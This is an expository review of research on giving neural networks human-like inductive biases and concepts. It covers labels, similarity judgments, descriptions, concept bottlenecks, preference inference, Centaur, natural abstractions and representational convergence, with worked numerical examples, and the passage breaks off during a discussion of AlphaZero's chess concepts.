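The match with people's judgments also depended on the categories, and was poorer in nearly all comparisons when tasks were based on textures and parts of objects. Demircan and colleagues did not train on human similarity judgments, but CLIP had learned from captions that people wrote. They acknowledge that their tasks depend on the concepts CLIP can represent.

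### Why a network's history matters

The same transformer design can fail at a compositional task after ordinary training and succeed after meta-learning. Whether a neural network has a bias toward composition therefore depends on how it was trained. Griffiths and colleagues, including McCoy, extend this point to large language models, arguing that failures of networks trained from scratch are no longer good evidence about what pretrained networks can do.

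Their evidence includes combinations unlikely to have appeared in the training data, such as a Shakespearean poem proving that there are infinitely many prime numbers. Even for GPT-2, an early language model, about 67 percent of generated sentences had a grammatical structure that appeared nowhere in its training data. These new sentences mostly followed the rules of grammar, so mistakes don't explain most of the novelty.

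Griffiths and colleagues use this evidence to question whether the human mind works by manipulating symbols. They suggest that symbolic systems such as grammar and logic describe the problems a mind has to solve, while something closer to a neural network may solve them approximately. The approximation may also explain where people depart from the rules.

They do not claim that the models match human inductive biases, and they concede several gaps. Changes in spelling, capitalization or tone could still lead the language models of the time to give unsafe answers, and common patterns in the training data could interfere with reasoning. Image generators sometimes attached properties to the wrong objects. People are also imperfect reasoners, and their beliefs about the world affect whether they judge an argument to be valid.

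### Did people supply the structure anyway?

One objection is that meta-learning just moves the engineer's knowledge from the network into the practice tasks. Someone had to decide that the blue circle belonged with the red circle. Lake and Baroni wrote the program that generated rules for their network, and McCoy and Griffiths wrote down the prior. Large language models don't need hand-made tasks, but they train on data that people had already structured.

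Research on how languages change strengthens the objection. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* describes earlier Bayesian models in which each generation learns a language from the previous one. Over time, the original language stops having an effect, and the learners' prior alone determines which languages survive.

Suppose there are two languages, one regular and one irregular, and learners give the regular one a prior probability of 80 percent. Each learner hears one sentence, which matches the speaker's language 70 percent of the time, and then adopts each language with the probability that Bayes' rule gives it. Even if the first speaker uses the irregular language, the next learner has a 71 percent chance of adopting the regular one. The chance rises to 79 percent in the next generation and then approaches 80. If real languages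 develop in a similar way, a network trained on human text learns from data shaped by human biases.

But structured data are not enough. Every command in SCAN follows strict rules, yet networks trained on it in the ordinary way failed. Lake and Baroni also used ordinary training on all the material from their 100,000 practice tasks, without showing the network which examples went with each phrase. Further training on the 14 examples did not improve its accuracy on the human task, so the network needed practice at using examples as well as the structure in them.

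The objection shows that these networks did not discover compositionality without human help. But Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument that a network needs symbolic machinery to behave systematically still fails, because Lake and Baroni's transformer behaved systematically without it. The objection also doesn't count against Lake and colleagues, who never cared whether the structure was innate, programmed or learned.

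We have to count practice as experience when we judge data efficiency. McCoy and Griffiths' network needed only a tenth of the usual number of examples to learn a new language, but it had first gone through 25,000 rounds of practice on other languages. That practice can still be worthwhile if it helps with many later tasks.

People don't acquire all their structure on their own either. They learn languages shaped by earlier generations and spend years at school learning mathematics and other formal systems. Griffiths and colleagues leave open whether a network could acquire compositionality without so much training on symbolic systems, from experience closer to a child's. Such a network would be much stronger evidence against the objection than another high score from a model trained on code.

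## Telling a learner what people mean

A language model learns human-meaningful structure from text that people wrote for other reasons. People can also give a learner signals on purpose, by labeling a picture, comparing it with others, describing it, or making choices that show what they want. None of these signals fully determines a concept, so what the learner infers also depends on its inductive bias.

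### Labels

The most common signal is a class label, which is the category a person chose for an example. The network gives each category a probability, and the loss is the surprisal of the chosen category, meaning the negative logarithm of its probability. Language models use the same measure for words, but here the logarithm is natural. If the label is "cat" and the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.6, the loss is −ln 0.6, or about 0.51, and training raises that probability. A choice among 1,000 categories carries at most about 10 bits of information (log₂ 1,000).

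Labels show how people categorize things but not which features they use, which is why a network can learn "cat" from texture. Labels also don't show how categories are related. If a network gives the correct label, "cat", a probability of 0.6, its cross-entropy loss is 0.51 whether the other 0.4 goes to "dog" or to "truck", although most people would find the second mistake much stranger.

Researchers can get more information from each picture by asking several people to label it and using the spread of their answers as a soft label. Suppose seven people out of ten say "cat" and three say "dog". The loss becomes −0.7 ln *p*(cat) − 0.3 ln *p*(dog), which is lowest when the network assigns probabilities of 0.7 to "cat" and 0.3 to "dog". The label shows that this cat looks somewhat like a dog and not at all like a truck. In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019), Joshua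 Peterson and colleagues collected about 50 answers for each of 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. Networks trained on these soft labels did better on new kinds of pictures and resisted adversarial changes better than networks trained on single labels.

A soft label doesn't show why people disagreed. The picture may be blurry, or two groups of people may define the category differently. Nearly everyone gives the same answer for a clear picture, so asking more people adds little.

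### Similarity judgments

Odd-one-out judgments, which Demircan and colleagues used to test networks, can also serve as training data. Each answer is a choice among three pictures, so it carries at most log₂ 3 (about 1.6) bits, much less than a label can carry. But the judgments can relate things from any categories, including things that have no name.

Suppose a network rates the similarity of a cat and a rug at 2, perhaps because both are furry, and rates cat and dog at 0.5 and dog and rug at 0.5. To turn these ratings into a prediction, a softmax function raises *e* to the power of each rating and divides by the total:

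P(rug is odd) = *e*^0.5 / (*e*^2 + *e*^0.5 + *e*^0.5) = 0.15.

When the rug is the odd one out, the cat and the dog are the remaining pair, so their rating goes in the numerator of the rug's probability. The network gives the dog a probability of 0.69 of being the odd one out and the rug 0.15. If people choose the rug, the loss is −ln 0.15, or 1.87. The slope of the loss is −0.85 for the cat-dog rating, 0.69 for cat-rug, and 0.15 for dog-rug. Training therefore moves the cat and the dog together and moves the rug away from both, mostly from the cat. If one step of size 1 could change the ratings directly, the rug's probability would rise from 0.15 to 0.43.

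People can't supply enough of these comparisons to cover a large collection of pictures. THINGS, a set of photographs of 1,854 kinds of object, allows about a billion triplets, and ImageNet allows vastly more. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024; published in *Nature* in 2025), Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues trained a model on people's answers and used it to predict the rest.

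The researchers started with a large version of the caption-trained network SigLIP and left its weights unchanged. They learned only a transformation of its output, *x*′ = *Wx* + *b*, that made its similarities fit people's judgments on THINGS. They fitted it to estimates of how people's answers would divide among the three pictures, so that its predictions would be divided where people's answers were. A penalty kept *W* close to a simple rescaling, which preserved what SigLIP had learned about closely related things. The resulting network, the teacher, matched people's choices on 61.7 percent of test triplets. Because people disagree with one another, the researchers put the highest achievable score at 66.7 percent.

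They then used the teacher to sort ImageNet photographs into broad clusters. For each new triplet, they drew two pictures from one cluster and a third from another, and recorded the probability the teacher gave each picture of being the odd one out. Finally, they fine-tuned other vision networks, the students, to reproduce those probabilities. For one triplet, the loss is

*p*₁ ln(*p*₁/*q*₁) + *p*₂ ln(*p*₂/*q*₂) + *p*₃ ln(*p*₃/*q*₃),

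where the *p*s are the teacher's probabilities and the *q*s are the student's. If the teacher gives the rug 0.80, the dog 0.15 and the cat 0.05, the network in the earlier example has a loss of 1.03. The loss is zero only if the student matches all three numbers. A second penalty kept the students' weights near their starting values.

To test the students, the researchers collected new odd-one-out judgments from 473 people at three levels. Some triplets mixed very different kinds of things, some came from one category, and some tested the boundary between categories. The table gives the percentage of triplets on which the networks matched the majority of people. Guessing would match on 33 percent. The last column shows how often one person matched the majority of the others.

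| Triplets | Networks before | Networks after | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very different things | 36.1 to 57.4 | 65.7 to 68.6 | 61.9 |
| Within one category | 46.0 to 62.9 | 58.9 to 62.9 | 65.9 |
| Category boundaries | 70.4 to 93.7 | up to 93.2 | 89.2 |

The largest gains were in comparisons between very different things, as Muttenthaler and colleagues had predicted. Training on labels teaches a network to tell one breed of dog from another but does little to teach it that dogs and fish are both animals. Before fine-tuning, one vision transformer represented lizards much like some plants and fruits that shared their color, texture or background. Afterwards, it represented them more like other animals. The students' uncertainty also became more human. On the broadest triplets, its correlation with people's response times was between −0.01 and 0.18 before fine-tuning and between 0.48 and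 0.51 afterwards.

The fine-tuned networks were also better at some practical tasks. The researchers gave four of them one labeled example of each category in ten collections of pictures, and accuracy rose in 32 of the 40 cases. The networks also improved on tests where the training and test pictures show different varieties of the same category. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that networks tend to misclassify, accuracy rose by as much as 9.5 percentage points.

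These results support the data-efficiency claim, because networks with more human-like representations usually learned more from one example. But the students also learned from a strong network, so comparing them before and after fine-tuning can't show how much of the practical gain came from the human judgments. The evidence on similarity itself is clearer, because every participant in a further study sided more often with the fine-tuned network when it disagreed with an unaligned one.

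Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that people and cultures differ in what they find similar, and that human judgments contain mistakes a machine should not copy. Their method also gives each pair of pictures the same similarity in every setting.

### Similar in what respect?

People's judgments of similarity depend on context. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of pictures of a dog, a canoe and a horse pulling a cart. The paper's model without context picked the dog as the odd one out, since the other two pictures show vehicles. A person who also saw a picture of a deer picked the canoe.

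They modeled this by letting the context picture change how much each direction in a network's representation counts. Suppose two of these directions stand for "animal" and "vehicle". The horse-cart shares only "animal" with the dog and only "vehicle" with the canoe. If the weights are 1.0 for "animal" and 1.2 for "vehicle", the horse-cart goes with the canoe. If the deer picture changes the weights to 1.5 and 0.8, it goes with the dog. The real model learns which directions to reweight, and they need not correspond to words.

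Born and colleagues tested the method on three of the networks that Muttenthaler and colleagues had fine-tuned. Unaided, the networks matched between 57 and 58 percent of people's choices. A fixed adjustment to the new task raised this to between 58 and 60 percent, and adding context raised it to between 67 and 69 percent.

Some of this gain may come from how Born and colleagues built the test. The original participants saw a central picture surrounded by eight others and chose the two most like it. The researchers turned each answer into six triplets, each containing the two chosen pictures and one rejected picture, which they counted as the odd one out. A network could therefore do well just by finding the picture least like the central one. The researchers acknowledge that nobody had asked the participants whether the two chosen pictures were similar to each other.

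### Describing a pattern in words

A description can convey how things are similar. Someone who calls a pattern "a U shape" has picked out one of its many properties. In *Using natural language and program abstractions to instill human inductive biases*, Kumar, Correa and colleagues (2022) tested whether a network would acquire more human-like biases by learning to predict such descriptions.

The researchers first needed patterns that reflect human expectations. They showed people a grid of 16 red and white tiles with one tile covered, and asked what color it should be if a very simple rule had produced the grid. The next person received the completed grid with a different tile covered. Over many rounds, patterns that people find natural become common, much as regular languages do when they pass through generations of learners. The researchers kept the 500 most common grids. For comparison,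 they trained a small network to fill in covered tiles in these grids. It was over 99 percent accurate, and they used it to generate a second set of grids in the same way. The two sets had similar statistics, such as the number of red tiles, but only the first came directly from people's guesses.

In the main task, a player uncovers tiles one at a time, trying to find all the red ones while uncovering as few white ones as possible. People did better on the human grids than on the machine-made ones. A recurrent network trained by trial and error did better on the machine-made grids, even though it had practiced only on human grids.

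The researchers then collected 9 to 12 written descriptions of each grid. A language model converted each description into 768 numbers, and the game-playing network had to predict these numbers while it played. Its loss was

game loss + *c* × description loss,

where *c* sets how much the descriptions count. The network needed no descriptions when it was tested, so they could help only by changing what it had learned.

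After this training, the network did better on human grids and worse on machine-made ones than it had before, so its pattern of success matched people's. Training with automatically written descriptions that listed the row and column of each red tile improved performance on both kinds of grid, but the network was still better on the machine-made ones, so words alone were not enough to produce the human pattern.

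Computer programs also worked if they contained similar abstractions. Kumar and colleagues used DreamCoder, a system that writes short programs to draw each grid and saves useful pieces for reuse. Training the network to predict numbers derived from these programs made it more human-like, but programs without reusable pieces had no clear effect. Grids that DreamCoder could draw with short programs also tended to have short human descriptions.

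This is good evidence that descriptions can transfer a human bias, but 16-tile grids are very simple. Kumar and colleagues note that collecting enough descriptions for realistic scenes could be too expensive. Descriptions also leave out whatever people take for granted, and a learner still has to connect the words to the right features of the world.

Later work reduced the need to collect descriptions. *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023) treats sentences as the hypotheses in Bayes' rule. In the number game, one hypothesis might be "powers of two". The method translates each sentence into a program that checks which examples fit. It also learns a prior over sentences from people's judgments. People only have to judge examples, because the method adds up the probabilities of all the sentences it considers.

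### Requiring named concepts

Engineers can also design a network to use human concepts, as in the concept bottleneck models that Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020. The first part of the network predicts named concepts from a picture, and the second part predicts the final answer from those concepts alone. To identify bird species in photographs, the researchers used 112 concepts, such as wing color and beak shape. Training penalizes mistakes about both the concepts and the species, so somebody has to label both.

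Koh and colleagues found that these models could be about as accurate as ordinary networks. A user could also correct a mistaken concept and get a new answer. For example, a doctor who sees that the model missed a bone spur in an X-ray can mark it as present, and the model will recalculate how severe the arthritis is.

However, a concept's value can carry information that its name doesn't suggest, a problem known as leakage. Suppose two species both have yellow wings, and nothing else on the list distinguishes them. The first part of the network could give "yellow wings" a probability of 0.95 for one species and 0.85 for the other, and the second part could use that difference to tell them apart. A person would read both values as "probably yellow" and miss how the network was using them. If the person corrected both to 1, that difference would disappear and the network might give a worse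 answer.

Rounding every concept to 0 or 1 would prevent this particular trick. The model would become less accurate, but the drop would show that the list of concepts was incomplete. Anita Mahinpei and colleagues found in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) that such models encoded information beyond the named concepts, and that the natural remedies did not fully work. Human names inside a network therefore do not satisfy the communication claim unless the numbers behind them mean what people think they mean.

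### Inferring what people want

Labels and concepts describe the world, but a machine that acts for people also needs to know their goals. One source is a comparison between two outputs, such as two answers from a chatbot. A reward model gives each answer a score *r*, and the probability that a person prefers A to B is

1 / (1 + *e*^−(*r*_A − *r*_B)).

If a reward model gives answer A a score of 1 and answer B a score of 2, it predicts a 0.27 chance that a person prefers A. If the person does prefer A, the loss is 1.31, and training raises A's score and lowers B's. Developers can then train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. Each comparison provides at most one bit of information and doesn't show why the person preferred A. A may have been more accurate or just more confident, and if those usually go together, the reward model can learn to reward either.

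A learner can also infer what people mean from demonstrations. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes what someone does and infers which rewards would make that behavior sensible. It normally assumes that the person understands the situation as the program does. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) argue in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* that this assumption can lead the program to infer the wrong values.

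They imagine Alice, who wants coffee and prefers a bakery to a fast food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only through a building she wrongly thinks is locked, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows the building is unlocked will conclude that she prefers fast food.

An observer can be very confident in this mistake, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose Alice picks her favorite place 95 percent of the time when she believes she can get into both, and always picks the accessible one when she believes she can get into only one. She goes to the bakery on a day when it is accessible from the street, and to the restaurant on two days when the bakery is accessible only through the building. If the observer assumes she knows about the shortcut through the building, the probability of these visits is about 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.002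 if she prefers the bakery, and 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.045 if she prefers the restaurant. With equal priors, the observer is 95 percent sure that she prefers fast food.

A better observer considers what Alice believes as well as what she wants. One visit to the bakery and two to the restaurant are what we would expect from someone who loves the bakery but doesn't know about the shortcut. If there is a 50 percent chance that Alice doesn't know about it, the probability that she prefers the bakery becomes 91 percent.

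Rane and colleagues tested this idea with mazes containing a pink goal, a yellow goal and large blue blocks. Some blocks had light blue notches that a traveler could walk through. The researchers simulated travelers who each preferred one of the goals and either understood the notches or treated every block as solid. One program inferred only which goal a traveler preferred, and another inferred this together with whether the traveler understood the notches.

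The two programs did equally well when the traveler understood the notches. In the hardest case, the traveler preferred pink but didn't understand the notches, and reached the pink goal in only one of three mazes. The program that considered only preferences confidently chose yellow, while the other correctly chose pink.

The researchers also showed the routes to 100 people. In the hardest case, 70 percent correctly inferred that the traveler preferred pink, compared with 98 or 99 percent who inferred the preference correctly in the other three. Across the four cases, people's average judgments correlated at 0.97 with the program that considered the traveler's understanding and 0.76 with the other, though four cases are very few for a correlation. The researchers had told people that travelers might not notice the notches and would always pick their preferred goal if they thought they could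 reach it. The experiment therefore shows that people can reason this way when told about the possible misunderstanding, but not how often they think of it themselves.

Rane and colleagues also derived a limit on how much worse an observer could do by ignoring a person's understanding. The limit grows with the largest possible reward and how wrong the person is about an action's effects. It also includes the factor γ/(1 − γ)², where γ is the weight a planner gives each step relative to the one before. This factor is 90 when γ is 0.9 and 9,900 when γ is 0.99, so mistakes can matter far more in long-term planning. The formula gives the worst case and doesn't show how large the loss usually is.

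The argument that observers have to consider what a person understands is convincing, but the title's call for "concept alignment" can suggest that they must also share the person's concepts. The successful program did not share the traveler's concepts. It represented the notches, which the traveler didn't know about, but it could also model a person who saw only solid blocks. A machine may therefore be able to interpret people while using different concepts itself, if it can model theirs. The researchers supplied the two ways of understanding the maze by hand, and they acknowledge that real situations have countless more.

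### Predicting people's choices

One way to avoid listing every possible misunderstanding is to train a model on how people behave. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) trained Centaur this way in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They gathered data from 160 psychological experiments, with about 60,000 participants and 10.7 million choices. They wrote out each participant's session as text, which might include the instructions, what the person saw, which key they pressed and how many points they got.

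The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion weights, to predict the choices. They kept the original weights fixed and trained a small set of additional ones, equal to 0.15 percent of the total. The loss counted only the participants' responses, so training did not reward predicting the instructions.

Centaur's average loss on participants it had not seen was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for each task. These losses correspond to giving the person's actual choice a probability of about 64, 56 and 57 percent, respectively. Centaur also beat Llama on tasks outside its training data. For example, it had trained on games with two options and some with more than three, but none with exactly three. On a three-option game, its loss was 0.42, compared with 0.62 for Llama and 0.98 for the psychologists'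 model.

Good predictions don't prove that Centaur uses the information people used. If someone has pressed the same key nine times out of ten, a model can predict the next press fairly well without knowing the task. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that much of Centaur's advantage came from such patterns in people's earlier choices. Centaur could beat psychologists' models even without a description of the task, but on other tasks it did worse than those models when the earlier choices were missing.

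In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) took the four tasks that Centaur had predicted best and either removed the instructions or replaced them with an instruction to always output the letter J. Centaur still beat the psychologists' models on all four tasks in both conditions. Given only a list of past choices, it beat them on two. Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues and doesn't truly understand instructions.

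That conclusion goes too far. Even without instructions, the text still described each trial, such as the leaves and branches of a tree and how many points the person got for planting it. A reader could work out much of the task from that. The order to output J is also a poor test of a model trained to predict people. The participants never received that order, and the text showed them pressing other keys, so the best prediction was that they would keep doing so. Liu and Ding also report that Centaur predicted people significantly better with the original instructions in every comparison. Still, their results do show that Centaur's high scores are weak evidence that it understands the instructions.

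Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, removed information more systematically. They trained their own models on Centaur's data and tested eight of them, all much smaller than Centaur, on 27 experiments. They measured how much of each model's advantage over guessing remained:

(ln *k* − loss with information removed) / (ln *k* − original loss),

where *k* is the number of options and ln *k* is the loss from guessing. With two options, for example, guessing gives a loss of 0.69. If removing information raises a model's loss from 0.40 to 0.45, it keeps about 83 percent of its advantage.

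The models kept 84 percent on average without the instructions. When the researchers also replaced what people had seen and the results they got with vague phrases such as "a shape" and "some points", the figure fell to −12 percent, which is worse than guessing. When the models were given only the past choices, it was −26 percent. These models therefore depended heavily on the content of each trial, though probably less than the negative figures suggest. A model that merely lacked information could still guess, but the altered text was unlike anything in training and may have led the models to make confident mistakes.

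Oh and Gobet propose using their models to estimate how much of people's behavior is predictable, so that psychologists can see where their own theories fall short. They don't regard the models as theories of how people think, and they limit this use to the kinds of experiment in the training data. On familiar experiments, all 14 of their models beat the best language model without this fine-tuning, but on 18 new experiments only 3 did.

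Predicting the next choice from a person's real history is also easier than generating a whole session. Binz and colleagues had Centaur play three kinds of game using its own previous choices as the history, and its results resembled people's. But Musslick (2025) argues that a simulator has to reproduce known effects across many tasks and work for new experiments, and concludes that Centaur isn't yet reliable enough to replace participants.

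Training a model to be a good assistant can make it worse at predicting people. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) compared language models before and after developers trained them to follow instructions or reason. The comparison used a larger collection of experiments, with about 208,000 participants. The trained versions predicted people's responses slightly less well in almost every comparison, and in one family of models the gap was wider in newer generations. People make mistakes that they would not want an assistant to copy, so training for good answers can remove what a model had learned about how people respond. By contrast, Centaur's training improved its predictions on tasks that were not in its training data.

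In the same study, the researchers gave the models each participant's age, nationality, education and, where available, clinical diagnosis. This information made almost no difference to how well the models predicted that person's responses. To interpret someone like Alice, a machine may have to learn what she knows from her own behavior.

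## Do capable learners arrive at human concepts on their own?

All these signals take people time to provide, and how many a machine needs depends on the concepts it already has. Suppose a learner has 1,000 concepts and a person wants it to use one of them. A yes-or-no answer about a well-chosen example can rule out half the candidates, so ten answers may be enough (2^10 = 1,024). If the learner lacks the concept, it will settle on whichever of its own concepts best fits those ten answers, and the person may not notice. Someone then has to teach it the concept, which usually takes far more examples.

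Young children can learn a word from a handful of examples, so they seem to start with the right candidate meanings. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, infer that children must do nearly all the work of finding possible meanings before they hear the word. If machines find the same possible meanings by themselves, people could teach them in much the same way.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

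John Wentworth, an independent AI safety researcher, has argued that capable learners will arrive at human concepts on their own. His natural abstraction hypothesis, set out in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), combines three claims. First, for most physical systems, the information that matters far away from the system fits into a summary much shorter than a full description of it. A gear contains a vast number of atoms, but someone predicting the rest of the gearbox only needs to know the gear's angle. Second, these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language. Third, a wide variety of learners will arrive at roughly the same summaries. Wentworth considers the hypothesis mainly empirical, and wrote in 2021 that researchers still lacked the tools to test it.

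*Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023), a review of this work, explains the reasoning with the example of a mouse fleeing a cat. The mouse doesn't need to track each of the cat's hairs, because noise soon drowns out any effect a hair has. The cat's position and direction matter much more, and they would matter to most other creatures too, whatever their goals.

Wentworth and David Lorell later put this into mathematics. They consider a variable that an agent uses to explain what it observes, and call it a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

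- Given the variable, the parts of the world it describes are independent, so one part provides no further information about another.
- Each part is enough by itself to recover the variable.

Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and treats the first 500 flips and the last 500 as two parts. If the first half contains 400 heads, we should expect about 400 in the second. But someone who already knows that the coin lands heads 80 percent of the time learns nothing about the second half from the first, so the bias meets the first condition. It also nearly meets the second, because the two halves will give nearly the same estimate of the bias. An estimate of a bias *p* from *n* flips has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which for 500 flips is at most √(0.25/500), or about 0.022.

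Most variables fail one of the conditions. We can't recover the result of the first flip from the second half, and a variable that never changes doesn't help make the halves independent. Wentworth and Lorell's physical example is the temperature of a gas. We can determine the temperature from any sizable chunk of the gas, and once we know it, the motion of molecules in one chunk gives us almost no information about the motion of those in a distant chunk.

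The parts have to be large, because a single flip gives little information about a coin's bias. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* describes an earlier version of the theory, which required only that the parts give about the same information when one is left out. For example, 999 rolls of a die give almost as much information about its bias as 1,000.

### What the theorems guarantee

Wentworth and Lorell imagine two agents that make the same predictions about two parts of the world but may explain them with different variables. Each agent's variables must account for everything that connects the two parts. If the first agent's variable is a natural latent, the theorem guarantees that anyone who knows the second agent's variables can work out that latent.

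In the proof, the two parts are independent once we know the second agent's variables, so those variables must contain any information the parts share. This includes the natural latent, because each part contains it.

No weaker condition gives this guarantee. The second agent could use the full record of the first part as its variable, because once we know all of the first part, it contains no further information about the second. It could also use the full record of the second part. The guarantee holds for both choices only if each part alone is enough to recover the first agent's variable.

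The result also holds approximately. In Wentworth and Lorell's worked example, someone flips a coin in two batches of 1,000, and its bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Suppose one agent tracks only whether the first batch had more heads or tails. The second batch nearly always has the same majority, so someone who has seen only the second batch has an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. The theorem then guarantees that an agent who knows the coin's bias would have at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that majority.

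These results depend on strong assumptions. The agents have to agree on how to divide the world into parts, and their predictions about those parts have to match exactly. A natural latent also may not exist for the parts they choose.

Even when the guarantee holds, the second agent may not have anything we would normally call the concept. An agent that stores the first 500 flips as a list meets the theorem's conditions, but it has the coin's bias only in the sense that someone could calculate it from the list. Similarly, researchers could recover the force of gravity from the internal numbers of the network trained on planetary orbits, even though the network didn't use the force when learning a related task.

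The theorems also don't determine which variables a learner uses to represent what it knows. As with the pictures of discs, one agent could use size and brightness while another used two mixtures of them, and each could still calculate the other's variables from its own.

### Do people even agree with one another?

In the comments on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, one critic objected that languages, cultures and academic fields develop different abstractions, even though human brains are nearly identical. Another cited traditional Polynesian navigators, who picture a third island while sailing between two others and track its position against the stars. Some Western anthropologists thought the third island was an emergency refuge, although it is sometimes imaginary. The navigators had great difficulty understanding a map drawn from above.

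Wentworth replied that people's needs do affect which concepts they use. A tribe on an equatorial island, for example, may never have a concept of snow. But he claims that the possible natural concepts are separate, with none arbitrarily close to another. Two people who both have a concept of snow will therefore have the same one, and a few examples are enough to establish that they are talking about it.

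This answers the objection about missing concepts, but Wentworth has not shown that natural concepts are separate in this way. Chan, Lang and Jenner point out that if they aren't, one learner might track how fast a gear turns while another tracks a mixture of its speed and temperature, and the mixture could vary continuously. Communication can also fail when both sides understand the same concepts. The navigators and the anthropologists could both understand islands and stars, but they still misread one another because they had no shared way of combining them.

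When Chan, Lang and Jenner wrote, the evidence on whether networks learn the same features was mixed. Separately trained image networks often developed similar features, but an early comparison also found features that appeared in only one network. A 2023 study found that small networks learning mathematical operations acquired different representations in different orders, even with the same design and sequence of training data.

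### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and three colleagues at MIT argued that networks become more alike as they become more capable. They proposed that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of the reality that produces the data. The name refers to Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind appearances.

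The researchers compared vision networks with language models by giving the vision networks about 1,000 pictures and the language models the captions. For each picture, they listed the ten other pictures that the vision network represented most similarly. They made the same kind of list for its caption in the language model, then counted how many pictures on the first list had their captions on the second. If a photograph of a beagle and its caption share three of their ten neighbors, they score 0.3. The score for two networks is the average over all the pictures.

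Better language models agreed more with the vision networks, but the highest score was only about 0.16 out of 1, meaning that on average fewer than two of the ten neighbors matched. Unrelated lists would score about 0.01, so the agreement was still far above chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or real disagreement. Some disagreement is unavoidable because a caption leaves out most of what a picture shows.

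*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) reviews later tests. In one, Schnaus and colleagues tried to match categories of pictures with their names using only the relations within each network. For instance, if cats are closer to dogs than to trucks in both networks, a program can use such patterns to work out which pictures go with which word without seeing a labeled example. With only ten categories, the researchers could check every possible pairing, and the best matches were perfect. A classifier built this way labeled 51.1 percent of the CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, compared with 10 percent for guessing.

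That is impressive for a system with no labels, though it still got nearly half the pictures wrong. Other results in the review are much weaker. Two language models had average correlations of 0.057 and 0.086 with brain recordings of people listening to stories. Brain recordings are noisy, so low correlations don't prove that the structures differ, but they are also little evidence that the structures are the same.

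Ramidi and Scharp accept that networks share some structure, but reject the idea that it must reflect a fundamental level of reality. It might come from the training algorithms, the way human brains process information, or conditions on Earth. People took the photographs and wrote the captions in the training data, and they chose what to photograph and describe. Two networks may therefore agree because people put the same categories into both datasets.

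People can use a concept to instruct a machine whether the machine found it in nature or learned it from captions, so the source of the agreement hardly matters for the communication claim. It matters more for predicting when agreement will fail. If networks get their human concepts from human data, we should expect less agreement in fields where people have written little, or where a machine learns mostly from its own experience.

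### Which networks are most like people

Agreement between networks doesn't show that they agree with people. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) directly tested whether language models agree with people, using 77 models and 128 everyday things, such as lions, banjos and cars. Each model answered about 35,000 questions of the form "Which item is most similar to a lion: a banjo or a car?" The researchers used the answers to place the 128 things in a 30-dimensional space, where similar things are close together. They compared this space with one derived from millions of human judgments.

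Models trained to follow instructions were clearly more human-like than models without that training. Neither the number of weights, which ranged from 100 million to 42 billion, nor training on images as well as text had much influence. The paper is less clear about what else mattered. Its abstract highlights the size of the attention heads, the components that relate words to one another, while its main chart lists other measures of a network's width and how much text it can take in at once.

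The result for instruction training seems to conflict with Binz and colleagues' finding that such training makes models slightly worse at predicting people's responses. The two studies measured different things, and a model could judge lions and banjos as people do without making people's mistakes. But the prompt may also have favored the instruction-trained models. It required them to respond only with the name of an item, and a model that follows instructions poorly would give more erratic answers even if it had the same concepts.

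Comparing a network's internal numbers with people's judgments avoids that problem but raises another. Researchers often first apply a transformation to the numbers, much like the one in Muttenthaler and colleagues' teacher, and then check which network best predicts people's judgments. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested whether the network that predicts best is really the most human-like.

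Researchers adjusted 20 vision networks to fit 4.5 million human odd-one-out choices. They then used one of the adjusted networks to generate artificial choices with as much random variation as the human ones, and fitted the original versions of all 20 networks to these artificial choices. If the method works, the network that generated the choices should predict them best.

With more data, the method identified the right network more often, but its accuracy leveled off below 80 percent, even with millions of choices. That is well above the 5 percent expected from random guessing, but the mistakes were systematic. Some networks tended to win on choices that others had generated. Avitan and Golan traced the errors mainly to the adjustment, which changes the relations among a network's representations and so removes some of the differences the contest is meant to detect.

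A good fit after adjustment is still useful for predicting people's judgments, but it is weaker evidence that the network had human concepts beforehand. Studdiford and colleagues largely avoided this problem because they only rotated, shifted and rescaled each model's space as a whole, which leaves relative distances unchanged.

### Chess concepts, human and otherwise

AlphaZero is an especially useful test because it learned chess without human games, so it can't have copied its concepts from people. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), Thomas McGrath and colleagues, including former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, looked for human concepts in its network.

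The researchers took positions from human games and calculated the value of each concept, such as whether the king was in check or which side's pieces were worth more in total. They then tried to predict these values from a weighted sum of the numbers inside AlphaZero's network, at different layers and stages of training. Many concepts became easier to predict as AlphaZero improved.

They also used human concepts to predict AlphaZero's judgment of who was winning. Material was a good predictor early in training, and the weights of the pieces approached their values in chess books. Subtler concepts, such as king safety and piece mobility, became important later.

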